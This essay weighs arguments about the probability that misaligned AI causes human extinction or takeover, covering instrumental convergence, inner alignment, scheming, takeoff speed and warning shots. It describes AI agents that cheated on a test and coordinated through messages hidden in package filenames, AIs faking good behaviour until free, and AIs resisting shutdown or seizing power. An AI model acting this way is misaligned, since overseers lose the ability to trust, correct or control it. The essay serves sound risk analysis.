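Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument for expecting progress to stop just short of human ability. Alexander and Pinker had disagreed in 2022 about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do this easily, and a later OpenAI model has solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Alexander also cited studies that found a general factor of mental ability in rats and primates, and pointed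 out that the AI models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

Alexander has the stronger case here, because AI abilities have improved together and much faster than Pinker expected. But this part of the dispute is about how capable AI will become, and an AI that surpasses people at everything could still have the goals its makers intended. Pinker's point about experiment also holds, but it is about how quickly an AI could invent a weapon and has little bearing on whether it would try to.

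Pinker returned to the subject in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* A satirical scorecard by Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, lists where the two addressed the question of goals more directly. Alexander believes AI can acquire goals its builders didn't intend, by generalizing wrongly from its training or by finding shortcuts to reward. Pinker regards AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard, and calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points".

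### Whether AI has goals at all

Gowers used to dismiss the risk of extinction for a reason close to Pinker's. In an unreleased three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, he mainly argued that AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us, and that it was far from clear that it wanted anything. He now calls this a "layer-1" argument, meaning one that comes to mind at once and that people who know the subject answered long ago.

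Gowers changed his mind partly by deciding what "want" means. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, quotes his definition as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". This doesn't require feeling. We say that a cat wants to come in because it scratches at the door, without knowing what the cat feels. Gowers puts the probability that AI has wants in this sense at "basically 100%".

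His evidence is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, named after a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a cybersecurity test. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Training had made the agents very persistent, so those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. One noticed that other agents used the same store of software packages and that it could leave messages in the file names. This grew into a message board, and Cheung says about 1,200 agents ended up on it.

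Gowers breaks the probability of extinction into three factors:

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

Let W be the claim that AI wants anything, K that it wants us dead, and A that it could kill us. If the probability of W is close to 1, those of K and A must average at least about 71 percent for the product of all three to reach 50 percent. The incident settles W but leaves K open, since the agents wanted to pass a test.

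Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answers its title question with "nothing much". One can make the objection more carefully by accepting that AI has goals and questioning how strongly it pursues them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that "goal-directed" can mean different things. A utility maximizer always takes whatever action it expects to score highest on a fixed measure of how good the world is. It has reason to control everything, since controlling almost anything might raise the score a little. Grace contrasts it with what she calls a weak pseudo-agent, which makes some result more likely without searching for new ways to achieve it. Her example is a system that makes business plans for Walmart and forecasts its sales, but would never think of manipulating everybody's brains to make Walmart more profitable.

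Grace also argues that companies have reasons not to build maximizers. If a maximizer with slightly wrong goals is disastrous, a weaker version will cause smaller accidents, and customers will avoid it. Employers often prefer staff who reliably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unpredictable means.

MIRI replies that an AI must be persistent to be useful for long projects. Obstacles keep coming up, so the system has to notice them, find ways around them and refuse to give up. Early versions of ChatGPT seemed to have no goals and were bad at long tasks, and MIRI thinks these facts are connected. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger goes further and argues that the danger lies in the plans themselves, whatever kind of system carries them out. He imagines picking a random plan from all the plans that would achieve something extremely difficult, such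 as running a human brain on a computer. He thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because most plans that work for such a task also involve seizing resources and removing threats.

The evidence since 2022 has mostly gone against Grace. She thought demand might stay with systems that turn an input into an output, but companies now sell agents, and the agents in July did search for strange new ways to reach their goal. They were still far from the maximizer she described, because they were trying to finish particular tasks, and nothing in Cheung's account suggests that they would have pursued any goal afterwards. Bensinger's argument about random plans also assumes, as he openly states, that current methods produce something more like a random plan than like the plans of a very intelligent human, which is most of what needs to be proved.

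### Power as a means to other ends

An AI could seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that a few intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal, including staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. MIRI gives the example of an AI that wants to move a ball up a hill. A person in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall, and so is an engineer who tries to give the AI a different goal, because the ball would then be less likely to reach the top.

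The simplest mathematical version of the thesis relies on counting options. Suppose an AI ranks four possible futures at random. One follows if it lets people switch it off, and the other three are possible only if it stays on. Its favorite has a three in four chance of being among those three, so it will usually prefer to stay on. If 99 futures require it to stay on and one follows from being switched off, the chance is 99 percent.

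The conclusion of this example depends mostly on the random ranking. Developers do not choose an AI's preferences at random, and if they succeed in making it accept shutdown, the number of other futures makes no difference. Goals can also be easy to satisfy or concern only the near future, as Grace notes, and more power then does little to help achieve them.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis, still assuming that desires are random. He found that an agent would tend to keep its desires, leave less to chance, and choose actions that give it more choices later. He found no general tendency toward the other aims on Bostrom's list, and concluded that his results give Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weak support at best.

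In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that the concept is too vague to have made real predictions, that it predicts AI behavior badly even on the most charitable reading, and that sweeping claims made before there was anything to observe have rarely turned out well. He also criticizes people who use it to explain the Hugging Face incident. The general thesis can fairly be called vague, but the default argument needs only a weaker claim, that an AI with a large, long-term goal that conflicts with ours would have a reason to stop us from interfering. That claim is hard to deny. The difficult question is whether training would produce an AI with such a goal.

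### What training leaves open

To train an AI system, a developer chooses how to score its behavior, and an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until it scores well. The developer doesn't write a goal into the system, and no one can yet reliably determine its goal from those numbers. Systems with different goals can behave the same way in training and differently later.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this with a simple video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end anyway. But putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, so developers who notice this kind of ambiguity may be able to fix it with a small change to the training.

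MIRI divides the alignment problem into outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal for the AI, and inner alignment, which means getting the AI to adopt a chosen goal. The fear that an AI will grant our wishes too literally concerns outer alignment. MIRI considers inner alignment more basic, since developers cannot yet instill any chosen goal in a superintelligence.

#### Counting possible goals

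In an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why an AI would aim at anything other than what it was trained to aim at. They answer, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." To turn this into a probability, we need to know how likely each way is. The usual method, as the forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes it, is to argue that a superintelligence could end up with any of a vast range of goals, and that only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with our survival. Unless we have a good reason to think that training will produce one of those few, we should expect that it won't. MIRI compares the possible outcomes to lottery tickets, most of which lose.

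Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. Suppose a network has learned to read handwritten digits from 60,000 labeled examples. There are 10 to the power of 10,000 ways to label another 10,000 images, and almost all of them are mostly wrong. Counting would lead us to expect about 10 percent correct answers, the same as guessing. Such networks get more than 99 percent right, because training strongly favors some solutions over others. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the method with the creationist argument that evolution could not have found working proteins because almost all sequences of amino acids are useless. That argument fails because evolution does not pick sequences at random, and training does not pick goals at random either.

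Defenders of the counting argument have a partial answer. Engineers spent decades finding methods that let networks generalize well, but they have not had the same practice with the goals of superintelligent systems. The handwritten digits used to test a network also look much like those it was trained on, while a real opportunity to take power would look very different from anything in training. These points show that training could fail to find the right goal, but not that it will. Turning the number of bad goals into a probability requires some knowledge of which goals training favors.

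#### The comparison with evolution

MIRI supports the same premise with the example of human evolution, as do Yudkowsky and Soares in their book. Natural selection favored genes that made more copies of themselves, but humans do not care about copying their genes. We care about things that were once correlated with it, such as eating sweet and fatty food, and when technology improved we invented junk food and contraception. An AI might likewise come to care about something that was only correlated with high scores in training and, once it had the ability, pursue it in ways nobody wanted.

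*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile review of the book, complains that the book offers this analogy in place of evidence. The review asks for a theory that observations could support or refute, though it does not ask to see an unfriendly superintelligence.

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, disputed the analogy between evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution shaped human values only indirectly. It shaped genes, the genes built a brain with a reward system, and each person's values then formed through learning during life. Pope thinks AI training corresponds to that last stage. A child who finds ice cream rewarding learns to want more of it, as one would expect of a system that learns from reward. Pope also argues that human abilities grew abruptly after our values had formed because almost nothing our ancestors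 learned passed to their children until culture allowed it to accumulate. AI training already keeps what a system learns, so the same sudden jump need not occur.

Animal breeding may be a better comparison than natural selection, since breeders choose the traits they want. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich have compared AI development to domestication, in which people select for docility and against aggression. Humans bred for friendliness over many generations would probably be friendly, at least in conditions like those they were bred in.

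MIRI accepts that training is much less random than natural selection, but maintains that both find simple solutions that work well enough and then build on them. The evolution case proves that a strong selection process can produce minds with goals different from what it selected for. But it gives little evidence of how often this happens, because it is a single case and differs from AI training in several important ways. Someone who starts with even odds on the fourth premise should change their estimate only a little because of it.

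#### Learning by imitation

Much of today's AI begins by learning to predict text that people wrote. The computer scientists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system which only imitates people would not cause extinction, however good it became. As it improved, it would get closer to doing what the person it imitates would do, and that person would almost certainly not wipe out humanity.

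In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger replies that a system does not need to be human to model humans, "any more than you need to be a cloud" to model clouds. The process that best imitates people might be alien and have aims of its own. Cohen and Hutter consider several stories in which such a process, hidden inside an imitator, takes over its behavior, and find them all implausible. Training works against any departure from what a person would do, because it makes the imitation worse.

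Even if the result is right, it covers only part of how companies build AI. After the imitation stage, developers usually reward a model for completing tasks, and Cohen himself has warned that sufficiently advanced agents trained on reward would be likely to seize control of the reward. His work therefore supports a low probability of misalignment for imitation but a high probability for training on reward, which companies use heavily.

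### How far off the goals would be

An AI's goals will never match its makers' goals exactly, so the fifth premise matters a great deal. Grace argues that an imperfect match need not be a disaster. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different values after more thought. If an AI's goals fell within that range, a future with the AI in charge would be no worse than one with other people in charge.

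Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. If we left out the value we place on avoiding boredom, for example, the best possible future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that people leave out whole components when they write a list from memory, but systems that learn from large amounts of data make different mistakes. A human face without a nose would look very wrong, but image generators that have learned from photographs almost never leave out the nose. She cannot think of values close enough to ours that an AI would learn them from plenty of human examples, but different enough that acting on them would be a catastrophe.

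The faces are good evidence about systems that produce typical examples, but a powerful maximizer would look for an extreme one, the future that scores highest on the values it has learned. When researchers search for the image that a network rates as most like some object, they often get strange patterns that no person would recognize. Whether a small error is fatal therefore depends on how hard the AI maximizes, so Grace's earlier doubt applies here too. Nobody has measured how closely an AI's values must match human values to be safe, and people who put the probability of extinction above 90 percent must assume that training will not get that close.

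Grace makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and pretends to share its makers' goals until it is free to pursue its own. Such an AI's real goals could be almost anything, because training on its behavior would no longer correct them.

### Good behavior as a disguise

Carlsmith uses the term "scheming" for an AI that performs well in training largely because doing so will help it, or other AI systems, gain power later. MIRI compares testing for scheming to giving a politician power in a board game to find out whether they would abuse it in office. The politician knows that somebody is watching. Even fairly unintelligent people can "lay low and act nice" until a chance appears, so a superintelligence certainly could. Nobody can learn what an AI would do with a real chance to take over until it has one, and humanity might not survive if the AI takes it.

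In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (2023), David Wheaton argues that for an AI to scheme, it would have to develop a long-term goal, and enough awareness of its situation to protect that goal, before it had a good understanding of what its developers wanted. He considers this order unlikely because language models learn what people want from ordinary text, early in training and before anyone trains them to pursue long projects. By the time a model starts to form goals, it already understands the intended one, so training can push the model straight toward it.

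MIRI would answer that a model can identify what its developers want without having the same goals, just as it can pass an ethics test without having human values. Wheaton's figure also excludes AI that openly or secretly pursues reward by any means, which he treats as a different problem. The agents that cheated on OpenAI's test seem closer to that kind of AI. Someone could therefore accept his 1 percent estimate and still think dangerous misalignment is likely.

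In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that fairly standard methods would produce a schemer if developers used them to train a goal-directed AI sophisticated enough to scheme. He bases this partly on a weaker, "hazy" version of the counting argument: scheming deserves substantial weight because many different goals could lead to it and we do not know how training selects among them. He also worries that training an AI to pursue ambitious goals over long periods could give it the kind of goal that makes scheming worthwhile.

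The sixth premise is sound if it means that good behavior cannot prove an AI safe, but good behavior is still some evidence of safety, and some writers wrongly treat it as none. Suppose someone starts with Carlsmith's 25 percent probability of scheming, or odds of 1 to 3, and runs tests that would expose half of all schemers and never flag an honest system. If the tests find nothing, the odds fall to 1 to 6, or about 14 percent. The estimate would stay at 25 percent only if the tests could never catch a schemer. MIRI cites early models' clumsy attempts to deceive their evaluators as a warning, so clean results should count as evidence of safety. The same tests would provide weaker evidence about a much more capable system, because it would make fewer mistakes.

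### What probability the argument supports

Defenders of the argument have made good cases that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, that an AI with ambitious goals has reason to resist interference, and that the same behavior in training can come from different goals. Recent agents are also evidence that AI will pursue goals persistently. The argument is weaker when it moves from what AI could do to what it probably would do. Defenders mostly assume that AI will pursue its goals without limit, that training will usually miss the intended goal by a wide margin, and that developers will not find the error in time.

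For these three assumptions to have a 50 percent chance of all being true, their probabilities must average about 79 percent, each given the ones before it. For a 90 percent chance, the average must be about 97 percent. MIRI's figure for extinction requires roughly that much confidence, since extinction through misaligned AI cannot be more likely than misaligned AI. The argument as it stands gives no reason to be that sure of any of the three assumptions, and the counting argument and the evolution analogy are too weak to provide one.

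But estimates near 1 percent are hard to defend too. They require confidence that training will reliably give the right goals to systems far more capable than any so far, and the best-known argument for such a figure covers only one kind of misalignment. Carlsmith's 25 percent is a reasonable starting point for scheming, and the chance that an AI would pursue reward adds to the overall risk of misalignment. For a superintelligence built with methods like today's, 20 to 50 percent seems a fair estimate of the chance of dangerous misalignment, though this range is a judgment and does not follow from the premises. Even a 50 percent chance of misalignment would give a p(doom) of 50 percent from this cause only if such an AI were certain to be built and certain to defeat humanity.

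## Whether a misaligned AI could disempower humanity

An AI with dangerous goals causes an existential catastrophe only if nobody can stop it. Carlsmith's fifth premise covers most of this question, and his reviewers' estimates of its probability ranged from 0.5 to 95 percent. Part of this spread is probably because some people imagine one program about as able as a clever person, while others imagine millions of programs that think much faster than any human.

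### Speed, numbers and research

MIRI bases its case on the physical differences between computers and brains. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a computer's working memory can be far larger than a person's. The width of the human birth canal limited how big our brains could grow, but developers can enlarge an AI by adding chips. Once they have trained one expert AI, they can also run as many exact copies of it as their chips allow.

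MIRI expects AI to pass through the human range quickly, as it did in the board game Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. One program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of practice, without seeing any human games.

Go is an unusually favorable case, because a program can play millions of games against itself and find out immediately who won. A biologist, however fast a thinker, has to wait for cells to grow. The transistor figure also describes the speed of parts rather than whole minds, and one thought may take an enormous number of switching operations. But current systems already write text and code far faster than people, so it is safe to assume that AI would have a large speed advantage in work that a computer can do alone.

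AI might not need to be cleverer than us to disempower us. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that systems of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated against us. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if it works like a human brain, expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AIs at human level and human speed.

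Research is the most important advantage because it can produce all the others. A large workforce of AI scientists could develop technology that nobody has prepared for, including better AI. But these abilities don't give an AI power by themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that a system can excel at mathematics or programming and have little influence outside the setting where people use it. How much damage it could do depends on what people connect it to, how long it runs without supervision, and how well they watch it.

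### Why there may be only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into Before, when no AI could take over even if it tried, and After, when some AI could. During Before, people survive their mistakes and can learn from them. Developers can test their safety methods only on AIs that couldn't take over, but the methods have to work the first time they face one that could. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes failures you can observe from a failure that "kills the observer", and adds that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between the two periods, because developers still have to cross it.

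The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground for years, but after launch nobody can reach the probe to repair it, and software updates can fix only some errors. Good engineers prepare with extreme care, and some missions still fail.

Part of the claim is true almost by definition. If anyone ever builds an AI that could take over, somebody will be the first to run one, and nobody will be able to correct the mistake if it succeeds. But many space probes work on their first flight, because engineers know what space is like and can reproduce much of it on the ground. Having only one attempt makes failure permanent but doesn't make it likely. The likelihood depends on how much developers can learn from weaker systems.

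The phrase "one attempt" is too optimistic in one way, since people would have to solve the problem again for each later, stronger AI. If each of ten generations has a 95 percent chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are safe is about 60 percent. The real figure could be higher, because each safe generation could help people check the next.

### How fast AI would pass human ability

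Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Christiano have argued about its speed for years, including in a long written debate in 2021.

Yudkowsky has traditionally expected the rise from human-level to superhuman AI to take days, weeks or perhaps months. He thinks that human brains are inefficient, that human institutions are even more so, and that AI would therefore soon be much better than people at improving AI. Each improvement would make the next one easier. In the scenario he made famous, this happens inside one small project while the rest of the world goes on much as before.

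Christiano expects a smoother rise, because when a technology is very profitable, many people work on it, and somebody usually builds a worse version before anybody builds a great one. He proposed testing this view by whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, compared with the usual 3 percent or so. Even a "slow" takeoff would change the world very quickly, but everybody would see it coming.

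Byrnes, like Yudkowsky, expects AI to become superintelligent quickly, but for a different reason. He believes that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. His evidence is that humans invented everything from farming to rockets with one brain design, which fits in a small genome and differs little from a chimpanzee's. He thinks that once AI based on such an algorithm does anything impressive, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. The scenario *AI 2027*, which expects progress to come from today's kind of AI, estimates that the same step will take millions of person-years. Byrnes expects it to take two years at most, and perhaps no time at all if a single training run is enough to reach superintelligence.

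One objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm already. Byrnes answers that simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, sometimes go unnoticed for a long time. He concedes that this is rare when there are large profits to be made, and relies mainly on the cortex as proof that an undiscovered algorithm exists.

The evidence so far supports Christiano's view. AI has improved through bigger computers and steady engineering, and the public has been able to watch. But steady progress can have sudden effects. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and one serious mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the project less than 1 percent of the time. At 99 percent reliability it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Anyone who counted only completed projects would see almost none at first,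 then a rapid increase.

The speed of takeoff largely determines whether there will be warnings. In a fast takeoff, developers have little time to study AI that is dangerous but still weak, and governments have no time to pass laws. The outcome then depends on whether the first project got its AI's goals right. In a slow takeoff, some misaligned systems would probably misbehave while people could still stop them, and researchers could use weaker AI to help make stronger AI safe.

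One commenter on a forum copy of MIRI's position statement estimated that three years with AGI near human level would cut the chance of takeover to about a third. If the chance is 75 percent without those years, it would be 25 percent with them, and someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should estimate 50 percent. Another commenter thought people who rely on such a period are far too confident that it will unfold as they predict. They may be, and even if they are right, the time may not be used well. Christiano, who expects a slow takeoff, still put the chance of takeover at 22 percent in 2023.

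### The limits of long-range planning

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking and parts of science. They doubt it would surpass people by much at the kind of planning a takeover requires.

They distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, because engineers can judge the design before anyone builds it. Planning a company's strategy for the next ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can be sure the strategy is good until the company has carried it out. Taking over the world is also a long-term goal, and the humans opposing it would have powerful AI built for short-term goals. A misaligned AI would therefore need to be much stronger than humans equipped with such AI, not just stronger than people are today.

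Barak and Edelman think superior intelligence would not be enough for a misaligned AI to disempower humanity, because the value of intelligence shrinks as plans get longer. Complex weather models easily beat simple ones for the next few days, but far enough ahead no model does better than the seasonal average. Economies and wars are also chaotic, so past some point a brilliant planner can predict them no better than an ordinary one.

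Barak and Edelman argue that raw mental ability is not the key to leadership, and they cite test scores from the Swedish army. Male doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and members of parliament about 0.7. The executives nonetheless earned three times as much as the doctors. If raw mental ability were the key, they say, companies would choose their leaders from the top tenth of a percent.

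These scores are weak evidence about superintelligence because they compare people who differ only slightly, and an AI could differ from all of them by far more than a doctor differs from a politician. A takeover might also depend less on predicting the distant future than on reacting quickly to unexpected events, where speed and numbers help a great deal. One reader of the essay argued that an AI has to find only one plan that works.

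Another of their arguments has weakened since they wrote the essay in 2022. They expected training by reward to become much harder as tasks got longer, since an AI learns little from attempts that all fail. If each step has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps. Developers have nevertheless used such training to produce agents that can do a day's work or more. Barak and Edelman's main claim concerns timescales of years, so it remains untested.

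Their best argument is that short-term AI could help defenders write software that nobody can break into, and could monitor other AI. For this to work, the defenders' AI has to be trustworthy, and people have to put the defenses in place before they need them.

### Failed takeovers as warnings

In *The bullseye framework*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal sorts AI systems by their goals and their ability to conquer the world, and argues that AI will probably acquire acceptable goals before that ability.

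| | Would not try to take over | Would try to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Could not succeed | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| Could succeed | Friendly superman | Human extinction |

The argument for doom usually concerns the columns, and titotal thinks people neglect the rows. Almost every intelligent being we know of, including all eight billion humans, belongs in the top row. Complex software always has bugs, and developers will remove the ones that affect an AI's ordinary work but not the ones that would show up only in an attempt at conquest. Intelligence also can't replace experiment. An exact quantum simulation of even a few atoms would need more memory than there are atoms in the universe, so scientists use approximations and test them. An AI that needed new technology would also have to run tests, which would take time, sometimes fail and perhaps attract attention.

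A commenter on *The bullseye framework* replied that companies will train AGI in many of the skills that a takeover would require, such as strategic planning, computer security, research and running large organizations. This is a good answer to the point about bugs but a weaker one to the point about experiments, although a patient AI could do many of those experiments openly as part of its job.

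titotal's most original argument is that misaligned AIs would be in a hurry. An AI that waits until it is stronger may find that developers have replaced it with a better model that has different goals. It could then prefer a small chance of success now to none later. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes the same argument and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks a model that expects replacement within months may have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance". Most early attempts would fail, and people would learn from them.

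How much this helps depends on what people do next. Suppose four successive AIs try to take over, with chances of 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent. If people change nothing after each failure, the chance that one of the four succeeds is 59 percent. If they respond to the first failure by making further attempts impossible, the chance is 5 percent. An AI might decide to wait after all if it expects its successors to share its goals. titotal also believed at the time that AGI was at least decades away, which would have left much more time for warnings than most developers now expect.

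### Whether rival AIs would protect us

A world with many powerful AIs might be safer than a world with one. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a possible, fairly stable balance in which different AIs compete and cooperate for a long time and none of them rules. An AI that tried to seize everything would then have to defeat the others as well as us.

A balance of power among AIs would not necessarily protect people. European empires fought one another for centuries, but their rivalry did not save most of the peoples whose land they wanted, including many of their allies. Rivalry among AIs would protect humans only if some of the powerful ones cared what happened to us or were under our control. If all of them were trained with the same methods, finding that one was misaligned would be evidence that others were too.

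Byrnes also doubts that the balance could last. He borrows the term "free energy" for unused opportunities to gain power, such as profitable businesses that nobody has started and unsecured computers. A world with almost no free energy for a person can have a vast amount for a superintelligence. Christiano has suggested that trustworthy AIs could use up these opportunities first, leaving little for a misaligned one. Byrnes replies that if AI goes from nearly useless to far beyond human ability within two years, an enormous amount of free energy appears at once, and the first system to reach that level can take it.

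Byrnes believes that even if progress came in three or five steps, at least one step would be large enough for the newest AI to overpower everything that came before. Carlsmith has proposed that we try never to let any AI reach a position where it could kill everyone and take over. Byrnes agrees that such a position would be terrible but sees no way to prevent it. He thinks that one gaming graphics card could run the new kind of AI, so he expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to build it, too many for any government to watch.

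Byrnes's argument is strong if his premises about the new algorithm are right, but much weaker otherwise. If AI needs giant data centers, governments can inspect them, and defenders have time to get AI of nearly the same quality. Byrnes offers no calculation to show that one step in five must be decisive. The sudden superintelligence he describes seems much more likely than not to take over if its goals are bad. For AI that improves over several years among competent rivals and alert governments, a figure well below half is reasonable. A single probability of takeover averages over these cases.

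### From catastrophe to extinction

A great disaster, a permanent loss of control and the death of everyone are different events, though people often treat them as one. A disaster could kill a billion people and leave the survivors free to rebuild. AI could also take permanent control without causing a disaster, and people might live on in comfort with no say in their future.

Sienicki and Sienicki define three possible outcomes of an existential catastrophe: every human dies, civilization collapses and can never recover, or humanity permanently loses its influence over the future. More than one can happen. Evidence for a lesser harm does not establish a greater one, because people live in many places and some need very little of modern civilization to survive. Anyone arguing for extinction has to explain why nobody would survive, and anyone arguing for permanent loss of control has to explain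 why people could never regain it.

Let C be a disaster on the scale of civilization, and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all three endings if C happens. Then:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential catastrophe without C)

The last term covers AI that gains permanent control without any such disaster. The numbers in this table are invented, because Sienicki and Sienicki give none. They are based on the assumptions that somebody has built a misaligned superintelligence and that civilization never collapses for good unless AI has also taken control.

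| What happens | Probability | Permanent loss of control? | Extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI never causes a disaster or gains control | 30% | No | No |
| Disaster, then people recover | 10% | No | No |
| Disaster, then AI rules the survivors | 24% | Yes | No |
| Disaster, then everyone dies | 6% | Yes | Yes |
| AI gains permanent control without a disaster | 30% | Yes | No |

The probability of disaster is 40 percent, and humanity recovers in a quarter of those cases (Q = 25 percent), so the first term of the formula is 0.4 × 0.75, or 30 percent. The last term adds another 30 percentage points. Given misalignment, the probability of permanent loss of control is therefore 60 percent, but that of extinction is only 6 percent. If the probability of misalignment is 35 percent, the overall probabilities are 21 percent and about 2 percent.

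Whether extinction is so much less likely than takeover depends on what the AI would do with its power. It might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or to take the land and energy they use. But it would at first need people to run power stations and chip factories, so it could not survive without them. Byrnes acknowledges that this objection is common but thinks AI could learn to manage without people after very little preparation. He also describes a slower version, in which people spend decades building chips and robots for AI that already has power, and extinction comes only after that.

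An AI that no longer needed people might still keep them alive if doing so took almost no resources, but nobody knows how likely such an AI would be to care even that much. Christiano's figures from 2023 imply about even odds that a takeover would kill most humans within ten years of powerful AI being built, and the odds that it would kill everyone in that time must be lower.

MIRI's view that extinction is the expected result therefore needs support at every step. If misalignment is 80 percent likely and leads to takeover 80 percent of the time, the probability of loss of control is 64 percent. For the probability of extinction to reach 50 percent, the AI would also have to kill everyone in about 78 percent of takeovers.

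## The argument from many separate ways to fail

In Carlsmith's chain, catastrophe requires several things to happen, so each added step lowers the estimate. Other writers make a disjunctive argument, in which any one of several failures is enough for doom. They assume that AGI leads to catastrophe unless a number of things go right, and the estimate rises with each requirement they add.

### Colbourn's four unsolved problems

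Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on AGI, made this argument in *P(doom|AGI) is high* (2023). He names four unsolved problems: outer alignment, inner alignment, misuse by people, and coordination among the many actors who will have powerful AI. He argues that a method that makes progress on one or two of them leaves the others open, and that each solution would have to be close to perfect because a superintelligence would find any remaining weakness.

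Colbourn puts the probability of doom at about 90 percent if AGI is built. He attributes nearly all of the other 10 percent to "exotic exogenous factors", such as the possibility that we live in a simulation, so he gives almost no weight to the chance that researchers solve the problems in time. He is fairly optimistic that people can stop anyone from building AGI, so his unconditional figure would be much lower.

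Nate Soares of MIRI reasons in a similar way and puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 percent. He argues that survival requires many things to go right, though some people had understood him to mean that disaster requires an unlikely series of events. A leading developer must have enough time to align its system before a less careful rival releases one. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of this work without an AGI to study. Managers under great pressure must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. Soares leaves misuse out of his figure. He also assumes that an early misaligned AGI would defeat humanity, which is doubtful if AI improves gradually.

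### How much the number of problems matters

Suppose each of Colbourn's four problems has an 80 percent chance of being solved in time. The chance that at least one remains unsolved depends on how the problems are related.

| Relation between the four problems | Chance that at least one remains unsolved |
|---|---|
| All four stand or fall together | 20% |
| Half the time people solve all four; otherwise each has a 60% chance | 44% |
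| Each is independent of the others | 59% |
| At most one can remain unsolved | 80% |

If the four problems are independent and any failure is fatal, a p(doom) of 50 percent requires a 16 percent chance of failure on each. Colbourn's 90 percent requires 44 percent on each. These requirements are modest, which is why the argument appeals to people who think the problems are hard. But if either all four problems are solved or none are, the chance of failure on each must be as high as p(doom) itself, which is 50 percent in the first case and 90 percent in Colbourn's.

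The difference grows as the list gets longer. If there are twenty independent problems, each with an 80 percent chance of being solved, the chance of at least one failure is 99 percent. In the table's second case, where people have a 50 percent chance of being competent enough to solve every problem, the chance of at least one failure never exceeds 50 percent, however many problems there are.

Soares accepts this point. He thinks the requirements are correlated mainly through human competence, and that his estimate of survival cannot fall below the chance that he has misjudged how competent humanity will be. His figure therefore depends much more on this judgment than on the length of his list. His evidence for low competence includes the US government's ban on private testing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic gives his judgment only moderate support, since governments also helped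 to produce vaccines within a year.

Yudkowsky's warning about the multiple-stage fallacy applies here in reverse, since a long enough list of requirements can make survival look unlikely.

### Whether each failure is enough for doom

A commenter on *P(doom|AGI) is high* objected that Colbourn had listed problems without showing that any one of them would be enough to cause catastrophe. To show this for outer alignment, for example, Colbourn would have to argue that doom is likely even if people solve the other three problems, and then do the same for each of the others.

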